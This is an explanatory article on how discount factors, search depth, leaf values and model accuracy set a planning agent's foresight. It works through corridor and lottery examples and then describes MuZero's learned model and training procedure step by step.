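# Search-based planning with learned world models: how search depth and discounting set an agent's foresight

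## The parts of a planning agent and the limit each sets on its foresight

In search-based planning, an artificial agent uses a model of its surroundings to try out courses of action before it commits to one. A chess program does this when it works through possible moves and replies. Programmers give the chess program the rules of the game, but a robot or software agent seldom comes with such rules, so it has to learn its model, called a learned world model, from experience. *World Models* (Zidan, Pan and colleagues, 2026) traces the idea to an early control system of Jürgen Schmidhuber's, in which an extra module learned to predict future inputs from past inputs and actions. In 2018 David Ha and Schmidhuber brought the idea into modern deep learning and showed that an agent could train entirely inside simulations generated by its own model.

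Foresight here means how much consequences distant in time change what an agent does now, whatever the mechanism. How far ahead a planning agent appears to look depends on the discount factor in its objective, the depth of its search, the accuracy of its model over many steps, and the value estimate it uses for everything beyond the search. These are easy to confuse because a shortfall in any of them can make the agent choose a small, early reward over a larger, later one.

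### The basic quantities

Reinforcement learning, the branch of machine learning in which agents learn from rewards, divides time into discrete steps. At step t the agent is in a *state* s_t, the facts that affect what happens next. It chooses an *action* a_t, and the environment returns a *reward* r_t (a single number) and a new state. A *policy* π(a | s) gives the probability of each action in each state. A step may be a fraction of a second of motor control or a whole move in Go, so how much time a horizon of 100 steps covers depends on how long each step lasts.

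The agent tries to maximise its expected *return*, the sum of present and future rewards with later ones scaled down:

$$G_t = r_t + \gamma r_{t+1} + \gamma^2 r_{t+2} + \dots$$

The *discount factor* γ lies between 0 and 1, and a reward k steps away is weighted by γ^k. At γ = 0, only the immediate reward matters. The *discount horizon*, 1/(1−γ), is roughly the number of steps over which rewards still count, which is 10 at γ = 0.9 and 100 at γ = 0.99. At γ = 0.99, a reward 100 steps away keeps about 37% of its weight, so a large enough reward can affect the decision even from well beyond the horizon.

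A *value function* V(s) is the return that the agent can expect from state s onward if it follows a given policy. It obeys a recursion:

$$V(s_t) = \mathbb{E}\left[r_t + \gamma V(s_{t+1})\right]$$

A state's value is the expected next reward plus the discounted value of the state that follows. Learning algorithms use this relation to propagate value backward from a distant reward. The state just before the reward gains value first, then the state before that, and so on back to the state where the agent has to choose.

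A *world model*, given or learned, predicts the next state and reward that follow from an action. Zidan and colleagues write it as p(s_{t+1}, o_{t+1}, r_t | s_t, a_t), where o is the observation. The observation is separate from the state because a camera image rarely reveals the full state, so the agent must infer the rest from its history. They also note that many researchers now apply the term to any general-purpose simulator, while work on reinforcement learning often uses it only for a transition function plus a reward predictor. Planning requires this narrower sense, because a simulator that generates convincing futures without scoring them gives a planner no way to choose among them.

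*Search* runs the model forward from the present state under many possible sequences of actions and compares the results. It has to stop somewhere. The *search depth* d is the number of imagined steps before it does, and the *leaf value* is the estimate of all later reward that the planner uses at the stopping point. A candidate plan then scores

$$\hat r_0 + \gamma \hat r_1 + \dots + \gamma^{d-1}\hat r_{d-1} + \gamma^d V(\hat s_d)$$

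where the hats mark the model's predictions. All four limits on foresight sit in this one line. The discount factor weights the terms, the depth fixes where the sum breaks off, the model supplies everything under a hat, and the leaf value is the last term.

### Planning at the moment of acting, and planning in training

An agent can use its model at either of two moments. In *decision-time planning*, it searches when it reaches a state, chooses an action for that state, and searches afresh at the next one. *Brain-Inspired Planning for Better Generalization in Reinforcement Learning* (2025) lists PlaNet and MuZero among the notable examples. MuZero is a DeepMind program that plays board and video games by searching a model it has learned. Engineers have long used a version called model-predictive control, or receding-horizon control, in which the controller plans several steps, carries out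 the first one or few, and plans again.

In *background planning*, the agent plans before it has to act. It uses its model to generate imagined experience, trains a policy or value function on that experience, and later acts directly from the result. In *On the Role of Planning in Model-Based Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Hamrick, Friesen and colleagues (2020) give Dyna as the classic case, which uses an ordinary learning algorithm for the training.

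Decision-time planning requires computation at every step, whereas a policy trained through background planning responds almost at once. It is less clear which performs better. *Understanding Decision-Time vs. Background Planning in Model-Based Reinforcement Learning* (Alver and Precup, 2022) compared the two in domains that demand fast responses. Among classical methods, decision-time planning did worse, but among modern methods it could match or beat background planning, both when the agent had to learn while planning and when it had to transfer to a new task.

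An agent's foresight can't be judged by its search alone, because an agent with no search can still act on events hundreds of steps away if training has built them into its policy. Reinforcement learning researchers usually reserve the term "decision-time planning" for agents that consult an explicit world model. *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning* (2025) drops that requirement, so an agent could qualify even if nobody built a model into it.

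### A corridor with a reward at the end

Suppose an agent is at a junction. It can take a reward of 1 immediately, which ends the task, or enter a corridor that gives a reward of 10 after 20 steps and nothing before then.

With a perfect model and unlimited search, only discounting limits the agent's foresight. The corridor is worth 10γ^20, so the agent enters only if 10γ^20 > 1, which requires γ above about 0.891. At γ = 0.85 the corridor is worth about 0.39, and the agent takes the reward of 1 instead. At γ = 0.95 the corridor is worth about 3.6, and the agent enters it. The discount horizon at the threshold is only about 9 steps, less than half the length of the corridor, but the larger reward compensates for the longer delay. If the reward at the end were 100, the threshold would drop to about 0.794. Because γ sets how much larger a reward must be to make up for its delay, γ alone doesn't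 determine how many steps ahead the agent looks.

An agent that declines the corridor at γ = 0.85 is also acting correctly under its own objective. The remaining limits, however, can make an agent decline the corridor even when its objective favours taking it.

If γ is raised to 0.99 but the search stops after 10 steps and uses no leaf value, the corridor's score is a sum of ten zeros, against 1 for the immediate reward. Raising γ further, even to 1, doesn't change the score, because every reward it weights is zero. The same agent placed 12 steps inside the corridor would find the reward, 8 steps ahead, but it has to choose at the junction, where the reward is more than 10 steps away.

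A correct leaf value fixes this, even with a one-step search. At γ = 0.95, the state just inside the corridor has a value of 10 × 0.95^19, or about 3.8. The search therefore scores the corridor at 0 + 0.95 × 3.8, or about 3.6, the same score as unlimited search.

Changing the search's γ after training does not change the discount already built into the leaf value, so the γ in the configuration file may not be the one that governs the agent's behaviour. If the value function was trained at γ = 0.85 and the designer later sets γ = 0.99 in the search, one step of search scores the corridor at about 0.45, and the agent still takes the reward of 1. With ten steps of search, the agent enters the corridor, because the leaf is then ten steps from the exit, where the old value function gives about 1.97, and the total comes to about 1.8.

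The last limit is the model's accuracy, since the model may misplace the exit. If the model has the corridor end in a blank wall, neither a 20-step search nor a 500-step search finds a reward. If it puts the exit 30 steps away, then at γ = 0.9 the agent values the corridor at 0.42 and stays out, although the real corridor is worth 1.2. Searching deeper doesn't help in either case because the search explores the model's corridor, not the real one. Learned models are prone to such errors at long range because each prediction builds on the one before, so errors compound. The one-step search with a correct leaf value avoids this problem because it uses the model only for the first step.

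### Foresight from search and foresight from a learned value function

At γ = 0.95, an agent whose search reaches the exit enters the corridor, and so does an agent that searches only one step but whose value function has already learned what lies beyond that step. An observer at the junction could not tell the two agents apart.

If the exit is bricked up and the model is corrected to match, the agent with the long search turns away at its next decision. The agent that depends on its value function keeps heading for the exit until further training has revised the values from the exit back to the junction. But long search takes a lot of computation. With four possible actions per step, there are about a trillion possible 20-step sequences, while looking up a learned value takes the same amount of computation however distant the reward is.

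Hamrick and colleagues measured how far a trained network can replace search when an agent acts. They trained variants of MuZero on eight tasks, ranging from the video game Ms. Pacman to Go on a small board, and scored them on a scale from 0 (an untrained policy) to 100% (full MuZero, which searches both in training and when acting). A variant limited to one step of lookahead in training, and none when acting, reached a median of 46.7%. A variant that searched throughout training but not when acting reached 90.3%, so most of the benefit of search had evidently passed into the trained network. Search when acting still mattered a good deal in Go and in Acrobot, a task of swinging up a jointed pendulum. Hamrick and colleagues suspect that many popular test environments demand little sophisticated reasoning, so the 90% figure may not hold for harder problems.

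Search could not make up for a poor value function in the same way. In another test, they gave trained agents the true simulator in place of the learned model, which removed model error. They also had the agents use breadth-first search, which tries every action instead of favouring those recommended by the policy prior (the network's learned guess at good actions). Performance collapsed with any amount of search. They attribute this to the value function being least reliable for actions the agent rarely took, which breadth-first search evaluates along with all the others.

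Planners for continuous control are often designed to rely on the leaf value. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) contrasts TD-MPC2 with PETS. TD-MPC2 samples many short action sequences, runs each through its learned model, and adds a learned value at the end, which extends its effective horizon past the search window. PETS has no such value, so it must search further to capture distant reward, and it accumulates more model error as a result. The search window can be very short. *VIGOR* (2026), a method for control from images, uses 3 steps by default, which is standard for planners of this type. With windows of 5 and 10 steps, it learned more slowly but reached comparable final returns on the two tasks in the comparison.

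An agent that fails on distant goals may need a better way to judge imagined states, rather than a longer search or a better model. *The Objective Is the Bottleneck* (2026) reports a planner that searched a learned world model and succeeded 94.0% of the time with goals at an offset of 25, but only 26.0% of the time at an offset of 100. Replacing the cost it used to judge imagined states with one that had learned how reachable the goal was from each state raised success to 98.0% at both distances. The change did not help every model. On a checkpoint released by the original model's developers, the learned cost achieved only 34.0%, against 70.0% for a simpler cost based on position. That model's predictions drifted away from anything resembling a real state, and the learned cost, which served as the leaf value in the search, was unreliable on them because it had been learned from real states.

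### The choices a designer faces

The designer of a planning agent first chooses the discount factor, because it determines what counts as a good plan. The designer then chooses how the agent learns its model and how it searches that model, and after that how deep the search goes. If the model proves unreliable over many steps, the designer must also decide how much to shorten the planning horizon. Designers of robots that plan over predicted images and of agents built on language models make the same decisions under different constraints, because the length of a step and the computation needed to predict one vary widely. Someone who receives a finished agent works in the other direction, first measuring how far ahead it looks and then judging what a longer horizon would imply for strategic behaviour.

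## Choosing the discount factor

A designer usually starts from a span of time: a robot should care about the next ten seconds, an investment plan about the next thirty years. The discount factor applies per step, so the designer has to convert. If each step lasts Δt, a discount horizon of T requires

$$\gamma = 1 - \frac{\Delta t}{T}$$

Some designers prefer to fix the *half-life*, the delay after which a reward keeps half its weight. A half-life of h requires

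$$\gamma = 0.5^{\Delta t / h}$$

The half-life is also the longest delay that doubling the reward can offset, so it is easier to ask a client about than the discount horizon. When γ is near 1, the half-life is about 69% of the discount horizon.

| γ | Discount horizon (steps) | Half-life (steps) | Discount horizon at 20 steps per second | Discount horizon at one step per minute |
|---|---|---|---|---|
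| 0.9 | 10 | 6.6 | 0.5 seconds | 10 minutes |
| 0.99 | 100 | 69 | 5 seconds | 1 hour 40 minutes |
| 0.997 | 333 | 231 | 17 seconds | 5 hours 33 minutes |

Slowing a controller from 20 decisions per second to 5 while leaving γ at 0.99 lengthens its discount horizon from 5 seconds to 20. Keeping the 5-second horizon requires replacing γ with γ⁴, or about 0.961.

Economists and energy planners do the same conversion with yearly rates. A discount rate d corresponds to γ = 1/(1+d) per year. *Optimising for the long game* (Ruiz Manuel, Chen and colleagues, 2025), a review of models for planning national energy systems, gives 2 to 10% as the usual range, which corresponds to a half-life of about 35 years at 2% and 7 years at 10%. By its figures, a cost of €1,000 in 2050 counts as €671 in 2010 terms at 1%, €142 at 5% and €22 at 10%.

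Whatever the unit of time, the steps within one discount horizon carry about 63% of the total weight, and those within three carry about 95%.

### How much of the future the first decision needs

Distant rewards matter to a planner only if they could change what it does now. The *decision horizon* is how far ahead a planner must look before looking further no longer changes its first decision. Planning over a shorter period leads to what Ruiz Manuel and colleagues call end effects. For instance, an energy model that ignores everything after 2050 will tend to favour gas turbines, which are cheap to build and expensive to run, over a hydroelectric dam that would keep producing power for decades after that date.

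Ruiz Manuel and colleagues illustrate the idea with an example adapted from a 1984 paper by Bean and Smith. A planner in 2010 has to choose between two options. The yearly cost of the first rises steadily. The yearly cost of the second swings above and below that same rising line by a fixed amount. The planner adds up each option's costs to some end year and picks the cheaper one.

At a discount rate of zero, the choice depends on the end year, and no finite planning period is long enough to settle it because each new swing tips the total back the other way. At 3%, later swings count for less, and the choice stays the same for end years from about 2027 onward, which puts the decision horizon at about 17 years. At −1%, which gives later costs more weight than earlier ones, the swings grow as the planner looks further ahead.

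The discount horizon at 3% is about 34 years, twice the decision horizon in this example. The decision horizon can also be longer than the discount horizon. Suppose plan A earns a reward 1 higher than plan B's at the first step, then alternates between 2 lower and 2 higher. At γ = 0.9, plan A is better over an unlimited future, but a planner that adds up exactly 28 steps still picks B. It always picks A only from 29 steps onward, although the discount horizon is 10. At γ = 0.99, it always picks A only from 527 steps onward.

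Those long decision horizons come from a close contest. Plan A's advantage over an unlimited future is only about 0.05 at γ = 0.9, so picking B costs little. A clear winner emerges sooner. If the two plans never differ by more than D in any one step, everything after step N can shift the comparison by at most

$$\frac{\gamma^N D}{1-\gamma}$$

Once one plan leads by more than this, the planner can stop looking.

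A higher discount rate makes this bound shrink faster, and energy modellers use discounting to limit end effects. Many also assign each investment a residual value for the years it would run past the end date, which serves the same purpose as a leaf value. Ruiz Manuel and colleagues report that distortions remain even with both methods. Extending the model beyond the year of interest is more robust, but they found this reported in only 15 of the 181 studies they could assess in detail.

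### A discount factor high enough to stop mattering

As γ rises toward 1, the best policy may change several times, but in any problem with finitely many states and actions it eventually stops changing. A policy that is optimal for every γ from some value up to 1 is called *Blackwell-optimal*, after David Blackwell, who proved in 1962 that every such problem has one.

Grand-Clément and Petrik (2023), in *Reducing Blackwell and Average Optimality to Discounted MDPs*, give a small example. An agent can stop at once for a reward of 1. It can also take path A, which pays 6 after one step and costs 8 after two, or path B, which pays 8/3 after one step and costs 16/9 after two. The three choices are worth

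$$1, \qquad 6\gamma - 8\gamma^2, \qquad \tfrac{8}{3}\gamma - \tfrac{16}{9}\gamma^2$$

The agent stops when γ is below 0.25, because it discounts the reward of 6 too heavily. Between 0.25 and 0.5 it takes path A, since the reward is now large enough to justify continuing and the later penalty of 8 is still heavily discounted. Above 0.5 the penalty outweighs the gain, and stopping is best again. Path B never beats stopping, but it ties with it at exactly 0.75. Above 0.75, every optimal policy is Blackwell-optimal, and Grand-Clément and Petrik call this threshold the Blackwell discount factor. In this example the most short-sighted and most far-sighted agents both stop, so a designer can't infer an agent's patience from a single decision.

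The optimal policy eventually stops changing as γ approaches 1. The value of a fixed policy is a ratio of two polynomials in γ, so the difference between two policies' values either is zero everywhere or crosses zero finitely many times. There are finitely many policies to compare, so the last crossing is below 1. *Blackwell optimality in risk-sensitive stochastic control* (2026) describes this as a split of the range of γ into finitely many segments, each with its own optimal policy. The number of segments has no upper limit. Grand-Clément and Petrik show how to build a problem with only two actions whose best policy switches back and forth at any chosen list of values, so finding the same policy at γ = 0.9 and γ = 0.99 doesn't prove that it is optimal at 0.95.

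Computing the threshold and setting γ just above it seldom works. Allamigeon, Gaubert and colleagues (2026) show why in *Sharper bounds on the thresholds for sensitive and Blackwell optimality*. Their bounds depend on the number of states, the size of the rewards and the common denominator of the transition probabilities, and the threshold can lie exponentially close to 1.

Allamigeon and colleagues construct a problem that works like a lottery. The agent can do nothing, or it can pay 1 for a ticket that wins only if ten draws in a row succeed, each with probability 1/10. A winning ticket pays 1 at every step for ever. The chance of winning is one in ten billion, so buying a ticket is worthwhile only if the payments are worth more than ten billion, which requires a discount horizon of about ten billion steps. The problem has only eleven states, but a designer who didn't know its structure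 and relied on the general guarantee that Allamigeon and colleagues prove for problems of this size would need a horizon of about 37 trillion steps.

Such values of γ are unusual, and they also make a problem slower to solve. Allamigeon and colleagues note that the known limit on the number of iterations for a standard solution method grows roughly in proportion to 1/(1−γ), and that for some methods that learn without a model, the work required grows with the cube of 1/(1−γ). An agent that learns its world model also lacks the exact probabilities needed to calculate bounds on the Blackwell threshold. The threshold is useful mainly as a reason to expect that raising γ will eventually stop changing the agent's behaviour, not as a setting for γ.

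### Doing without a discount factor

If a task always ends within a known number of steps, the designer can set γ = 1 and simply add up the rewards. In a task that never ends, that sum can grow without limit for good and bad policies alike, so it can't rank them. The usual alternative is the *average reward* per step:

$$g = \lim_{T \to \infty} \frac{1}{T+1}\, \mathbb{E}\left[\sum_{t=0}^{T} r_t\right]$$

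Maximizing average reward per step suits work that goes on indefinitely, such as running a warehouse or a data network, and it spares the designer from choosing a discount factor that may have no basis in the task. It also penalizes delay without discounting. If the corridor task from the previous section restarted after every reward, taking the reward of 1 each time would average 1 per step, while walking the corridor would average only about 0.48, so an average-reward agent would not enter the corridor.

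Average reward ignores anything that happens in finite time. A policy that wastes its first million steps and then performs perfectly scores the same as one that performs perfectly from the start. A Blackwell-optimal policy also maximizes average reward, but Blackwell optimality favors the second policy over the first. Allamigeon and colleagues study a series of increasingly strict criteria from average optimality to Blackwell optimality. Average optimality, the least strict, can be much easier to reach through discounting. For deterministic problems, they cite a 1996 result by Zwick and Paterson that a discount horizon above 8Wn³ is enough, where n is the number of states and W is the largest reward. With eleven states and rewards of at most 1, that is about 10,600 steps.

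Average reward also makes learning harder. Grand-Clément and Petrik point out that a small change in the policy can change the average drastically, which is a problem for methods that improve a policy in small steps. Discounting guarantees that repeated updates of the value function converge on a single answer, and without it the updates may have several fixed points. Researchers avoid these problems by making assumptions about the environment, for instance that every policy eventually settles into a single recurring set of states. Checking that assumption is computationally intractable in general, even when the environment is fully known.

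### A sweep of γ in tasks that require information

Cooper and Velasquez (2026), in *Expected Free Energy as Belief-Dependent Utility for ρ-POMDPs*, tested how γ affects agents that have to gather information before they act. They ran two planners at γ = 0.9, 0.95, 0.99 and 1.0, with 500 episodes per setting, on three small tasks. In each task the agent pays for noisy observations of a hidden fact and then makes one final choice, which ends the episode:

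- In Tiger, the agent can listen at a cost of 1, with 85% accuracy, before it picks one of two options. The right one pays 10 and the wrong one costs 100.
- In Diagnosis, it can run two kinds of test at a cost of 1 each, with 80% accuracy, before it names one of four conditions. A correct answer pays 10 and a wrong one costs 50.
- In Bandit, it can inspect any of four arms at a cost of 0.5, with 80% accuracy, before it pulls one. The best arm pays 10 and the others pay 1.

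Both planners knew the true model and searched a tree of possible observations, to depths of 6, 3 and 2 steps respectively in the main experiments. They differed only in their objective. The reward-only planner counted rewards and costs, while the information-seeking planner also added a bonus for each observation, equal to the expected reduction in uncertainty. This bonus comes from active inference, a theory that treats action as a way of reducing surprise.

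| Task and planner | γ = 0.9 | γ = 0.95 | γ = 0.99 | γ = 1.0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Diagnosis, information-seeking | 86.4% | 89.2% | 97.2% | 97.4% |
| Diagnosis, reward-only | 88.0% | 88.2% | 90.2% | 89.6% |
| Bandit, information-seeking | 59.2% | 60.4% | 85.6% | 86.2% |
| Bandit, reward-only | 64.0% | 63.4% | 63.6% | 70.0% |

On Tiger, both planners chose correctly at least 99% of the time at all four values of γ. On the other tasks, the information-seeking planner changed abruptly between γ = 0.95 and γ = 0.99. In Bandit, it went from about two inspections per episode to five, and its success rate rose by 25 points. The reward-only planner barely changed over that range. The paper's main text describes performance as robust across the four values, which is true of Tiger but not of Diagnosis or Bandit.

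With 500 episodes, a success rate in Bandit is uncertain by about two points either way, so the jump is much larger than chance would explain, but the reward-only planner's small lead at γ = 0.9 may be due to chance. The gain in reward was more modest, with the information-seeking planner's average in Bandit rising from 5.41 to 6.23. In Diagnosis, the two planners earned almost the same reward at γ = 0.99 (−1.56 and −1.65), because the penalties for the extra tests nearly offset the reward from added accuracy.

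Cooper and Velasquez attribute the jump to heavy discounting, which they say cuts the effective horizon below the number of observations the agent needs. This can't be the whole explanation, since the discount horizon at γ = 0.95 is 20 steps and the Bandit planner used only about five inspections even without discounting. The reward lost by waiting may matter more. An agent that is 60% sure of its arm expects 6.4 from pulling it. Waiting one more step reduces that by 0.32 at γ = 0.95 but only 0.06 at γ = 0.99, on top of the inspection fee of 0.5. When another inspection is only just worth its fee, that difference is enough to change the decision.

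The switch lies somewhere between γ = 0.95 and γ = 0.99, but it can't be located more precisely from these data. That range covers discount horizons from 20 to 100 steps. In a similar sweep, it would be better to space the values by discount horizon, for example 10, 20, 40, 80 and 160 steps, than evenly in γ.

### Plans that the agent later abandons

Later rewards can also be discounted with *hyperbolic* weights instead of exponential ones. A reward t steps away gets weight 1/(1+kt), which falls quickly at first and then slowly. Fedus, Gelada and colleagues (2019), in *Hyperbolic Discounting and Learning over Multiple Horizons*, cite evidence from psychology, economics and neuroscience that people and animals discount this way. Hyperbolic weights also lead a planner to change its plans without new information.

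Suppose k = 1 and an agent must choose between a reward of 1 in 10 steps and a reward of 2 in 13 steps. The smaller reward is worth 1/11, or about 0.09, and the larger is worth 2/14, or about 0.14, so the agent plans to wait for the larger one. Ten steps later, the smaller reward is available immediately and is worth 1, while the larger is 3 steps away and worth 2/4, or 0.5. If the agent replans at this point, it abandons its plan and takes the smaller reward. Its preference switches slightly earlier, once the smaller reward is less than 2 steps away.

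With exponential weights, a reward of 1 in 10 steps is worth γ^10 and a reward of 2 in 13 steps is worth 2γ^13. Dividing both by γ^10 leaves 1 against 2γ³, so the agent waits for the larger reward only if γ is above about 0.794. The comparison is the same ten steps later, so the agent's choice doesn't change as time passes. With hyperbolic weights, the ratio corresponding to γ³ is (1+t)/(4+t), which depends on t, the number of steps until the smaller reward.

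Among discount weights that depend only on delay, only exponential weights are time-consistent. The economist Robert Strotz established this, as *Equilibrium policies when preferences are time inconsistent* (2008) recounts. Consistency requires that a fixed extra delay always shrink a reward's weight by the same proportion, and only repeated multiplication by a constant does that. *Time Consistent Discounting* (Lattimore and Hutter, 2011) extends the analysis to weights that change with the agent's age. An agent that counts all rewards equally up to a fixed retirement date is also consistent, because the date stays the same as the agent approaches it.

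*Sequential Extensions of Causal and Evidential Decision Theory* (2015) notes that a fixed-length horizon that moves with the agent is time-inconsistent. Receding-horizon control uses this kind of horizon. Suppose a planner looks 10 steps ahead, uses no leaf value, and can have either a reward of 1 in 8 steps or a reward of 2 in 11. At first only the smaller reward is within the horizon, so the planner heads for it. One step later both rewards are within the horizon and the planner prefers the larger one, but it changes course too late if the two routes have already split. A correct leaf value prevents this by including the larger reward from the start.

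In the worst case, an inconsistent agent never carries out its plan. *Generalised Discount Functions applied to a Monte-Carlo AImu Implementation* (2017) describes a simulated planner that could stay where it was for a small instant reward or travel to a larger delayed one. With a hyperbolic parameter of 1.8, it planned to stay for one more step and then leave. It made the same plan at every step, so it never left. The agent behaved consistently at every other hyperbolic setting in the experiment and at every γ under exponential discounting.

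When an agent's preferences shift over time, the best policy is no longer clear. *Partial Identifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning For Agents With Non-Exponential Discounting* (2024) gives the example of someone who buys a gym membership intending to exercise and then prefers to go home. A resolute agent would exercise anyway because that was the plan, a naive agent would go home, and a sophisticated agent would foresee going home and not buy the membership. Lattimore and Hutter treat the agent's successive selves as players in a game to prove that a rational policy of the sophisticated kind exists.

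A designer can end up with hyperbolic weights without choosing them. Averaging the exponential weight γ^t over all values of γ between 0 and 1 gives exactly 1/(1+t):

$$\int_0^1 \gamma^t \, d\gamma = \frac{1}{1+t}$$

An objective that averages the preferences of people with different values of γ can be inconsistent, even if each person's own preferences are consistent. An agent can approximate hyperbolic preferences by combining ordinary value functions learned at several values of γ. Fedus and colleagues built such an agent for video games and found that learning several horizons at once often improved on Rainbow, a strong game-playing agent of the time, even when the agent didn't act on hyperbolic preferences.

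### Part of the goal, or a setting to tune

Researchers disagree in practice, though not always openly, about whether the discount factor γ is part of the problem or a setting to tune. Reinforcement learning textbooks usually define it as part of the decision problem, along with the rewards. Many engineers adjust it along with the learning rate until the agent performs well.

The case for treating γ as part of the goal is strongest when someone cares about the timing of rewards. Money now can earn interest, and a patient may value a healthy year soon over one much later. In energy planning, higher discount rates often delay the adoption of low-carbon technology, and Ruiz Manuel and colleagues describe the choice of rate as value-laden because it shifts burdens between generations. An analyst who raised the rate from 3% to 8% to make a model settle sooner would be solving a different problem.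 In Grand-Clément and Petrik's example, too, the correct answer changes from one range of γ to the next. Changing γ for convenience may also affect behaviour in other ways, including how far an agent keeps its options open.

Sometimes γ describes a fact about the world. If a machine has a 1% chance of breaking down permanently at each step, its expected undiscounted reward is the same as the discounted reward of an unbreakable machine at γ = 0.99. The designer should then estimate γ from breakdown records rather than choose it by preference or tuning.

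In many applications, though, nobody prefers early rewards. In chess, a win on move 60 counts as much as one on move 30. Grand-Clément and Petrik observe that designers of such systems often introduce γ only to guarantee that learning converges or to reduce noise in its estimates. If γ does nothing else, a designer has no reason to defend a particular value, and may even get better results by planning with a smaller γ than the one used for evaluation.

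The two positions conflict only if the same discount factor must serve for both evaluation and planning. A designer can fix an evaluation discount that expresses what the people who live with the results care about, then vary the planning discount and keep whichever value produces the best behaviour under the evaluation discount. Cooper and Velasquez's success rates fit this pattern, because every correct diagnosis counted equally, no matter when it came or which γ the planner used.

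Tuning γ requires a separate, fixed discount for evaluation. A steady reward of 1 per step is worth 10 at γ = 0.9 and 100 at γ = 0.99, so an automated search over γ that maximised the agent's own discounted return would pick the highest value available even if the agent's behaviour never changed.

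## Learning a model and searching it: MuZero step by step

Once the designer has chosen a discount factor, the agent needs a model to plan with and a way to search it. MuZero provides a procedure for both, and many later planning agents are variations on it. Schrittwieser, Antonoglou and colleagues (2019) introduced it in *Mastering Atari, Go, Chess and Shogi by Planning with a Learned Model*, which *Nature* published in 2020.

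MuZero's predecessor, AlphaZero, had combined a neural network with tree search and played chess, shogi and Go at a superhuman level, but its programmers gave it the rules. AlphaZero used them to work out the position after each imagined move, list the legal moves throughout the search, and recognise the end of the game. MuZero uses the real game only to check which moves are legal in the current position. Deeper in the search, nothing rules out illegal moves, but the network soon learns to give almost no probability to moves that never occur in its training games. The search can also continue past the end of the game, where the network has learned to keep predicting the same result.

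In the 2019 tests, MuZero matched AlphaZero in chess and shogi and slightly exceeded it in Go. It also set a record for the median score across 57 Atari games. AlphaZero's design didn't cover such games because it was designed for two-player games with a single result at the end.

### The three learned functions

MuZero's model consists of three functions, which it trains together:

$$s^0 = h(o_1, \dots, o_t) \qquad (\hat r^k, s^k) = g(s^{k-1}, a^k) \qquad (p^k, v^k) = f(s^k)$$

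The *representation function* h turns the observations so far into a *hidden state* s⁰, an array of numbers with no fixed meaning. In Atari, h receives the last 32 frames and actions. In chess, it receives the last 100 positions, because the network can't predict some draws without them.

The *dynamics function* g takes a hidden state and an imagined action, and predicts the reward and the next hidden state. The agent imagines a future by applying g repeatedly, and k counts the imagined steps. The *prediction function* f takes any hidden state and returns a policy prior p and a value v.

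Each search calls h once. Each simulation then calls g and f at most once each, so search time grows with the number of simulations rather than with their depth.

### Training over five steps

MuZero plays games using its search and stores them. A training step picks a moment t from a stored game, computes s⁰ from the observations up to t, and applies g to the actions that the agent really took next. The number of consecutive steps is the unroll length K, and Schrittwieser and colleagues used K = 5 in every experiment. The loss adds up the errors in all the predictions along the way:

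$$\ell_t = \sum_{k=1}^{K} \ell^r(r_{t+k-1}, \hat r^k) + \sum_{k=0}^{K}\left[\ell^v(z_{t+k}, v^k) + \ell^p(\pi_{t+k}, p^k)\right] + c\lVert\theta\rVert^2$$

The reward term compares each predicted reward with the real one. The value term compares each predicted value with a target z. The policy term compares the policy prior with π, the policy the search produced at that point in the stored game. The last term penalizes large network weights θ.

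After the first step, g receives its own output as input, so training penalises errors that build up over five steps. Training a model to predict only one step ahead would not penalise this build-up.

The policy term trains the network to predict the policy found by search, which is usually better than the prior the search began with. The next search then starts from the network's updated prediction. *Learning and Planning in Complex Action Spaces* (2021) describes an inner process, the search, that improves the policy, and an outer process that learns the model, rewards, values and policy the search relies on.

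### How the value target reaches beyond the tree

In Atari, the target for the value is an *n-step return*:

$$z_t = r_t + \gamma r_{t+1} + \dots + \gamma^{n-1} r_{t+n-1} + \gamma^n \nu_{t+n}$$

To compute a value target, MuZero adds up n real rewards from the stored game and uses ν, the value that the search estimated for the state n steps later, for everything after that. Schrittwieser and colleagues used n = 10 and a discount factor of γ = 0.997. Since 0.997¹⁰ is about 0.97, the ten real rewards account for about 3% of the total weight that the agent gives to the future, and the search value accounts for the other 97%.

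The corridor from the first section shows how a distant reward reaches the targets of earlier states. Suppose the agent happens to walk all 20 steps and collects the reward of 10. At first, only the states within ten steps of the exit have that reward in their targets. The junction's target contains ten zero rewards and a search value from halfway down the corridor, where the network doesn't yet predict any reward. After some training, the network learns the values of the last ten states. The next time the agent walks the corridor, the search at the halfway point returns nearly 10, which becomes part of the junction's target. From then on, even a one-step search at the junction takes the exit reward into account.

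By this route alone, a reward 300 steps away needs about 30 rounds of playing and training to affect the present decision. The search shortens this because each search value already includes whatever the tree can reach.

In board games, MuZero uses the final result (a win, draw or loss) as the value target for every position, so information about the outcome doesn't have to travel back in stages. Atari games run for up to 30 minutes, which makes waiting for the end impractical. An Atari agent chooses an action every four frames, or 15 times a second, so its settings translate into seconds of play:

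| Setting | Chess, shogi and Go | Atari | Atari, in playing time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Discount factor | 1 | 0.997 | discount horizon of 22 seconds |
| Unroll length | 5 moves | 5 steps | 0.33 seconds |
| Real rewards in the value target | all, to the end of the game | 10 steps | 0.67 seconds |
| Simulations per search | 800 | 50 | |

MuZero trains its Atari model on sequences that each span a third of a second of play, but rewards 22 seconds away still influence its actions. The value function has to account for the rewards that come after those short sequences.

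It can do so only for rewards that the agent has already come across. In Montezuma's Revenge, a game with rare rewards, MuZero scored 0, while human testers scored 4,753. Changing γ or n would not have helped while every stored reward was zero.

### A model that predicts only what planning needs

MuZero's loss doesn't require it to predict the next image or board position. The hidden state must support correct rewards, values and policies, but can leave out everything else, such as the scenery in a racing game. Grimm, Barreto and colleagues (2021), in *Proper Value Equivalence*, work out when such a model is good enough to plan with. They call a model *proper value equivalent* for a set of policies Π if each of those policies has the same value in the model as in the real environment:

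$$\tilde v_\pi(s) = v_\pi(s) \quad \text{for every state } s \text{ and every } \pi \in \Pi$$

If Π contains every deterministic policy, a policy that is optimal in the model is also optimal in the environment, however much the model leaves out. Many models can satisfy this condition, because a model can predict anything about features of the state that never affect the value of any policy. Removing even one policy from Π can break the guarantee, because that policy may be the only optimal one.

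Grimm and colleagues show that, under mild assumptions, MuZero's loss is an upper bound on a model's error in this sense, so reducing the loss pushes the model towards value equivalence. They also used this connection to modify MuZero and report a small but significant improvement on Atari. But MuZero trains on the results of policies it has followed, a small part of all possible policies, so the guarantee doesn't cover plans unlike those it has tried. Consistent with this, *What model does MuZero learn?* (2023) found that searching without the policy prior usually reduced performance more with the learned model than with the true one.

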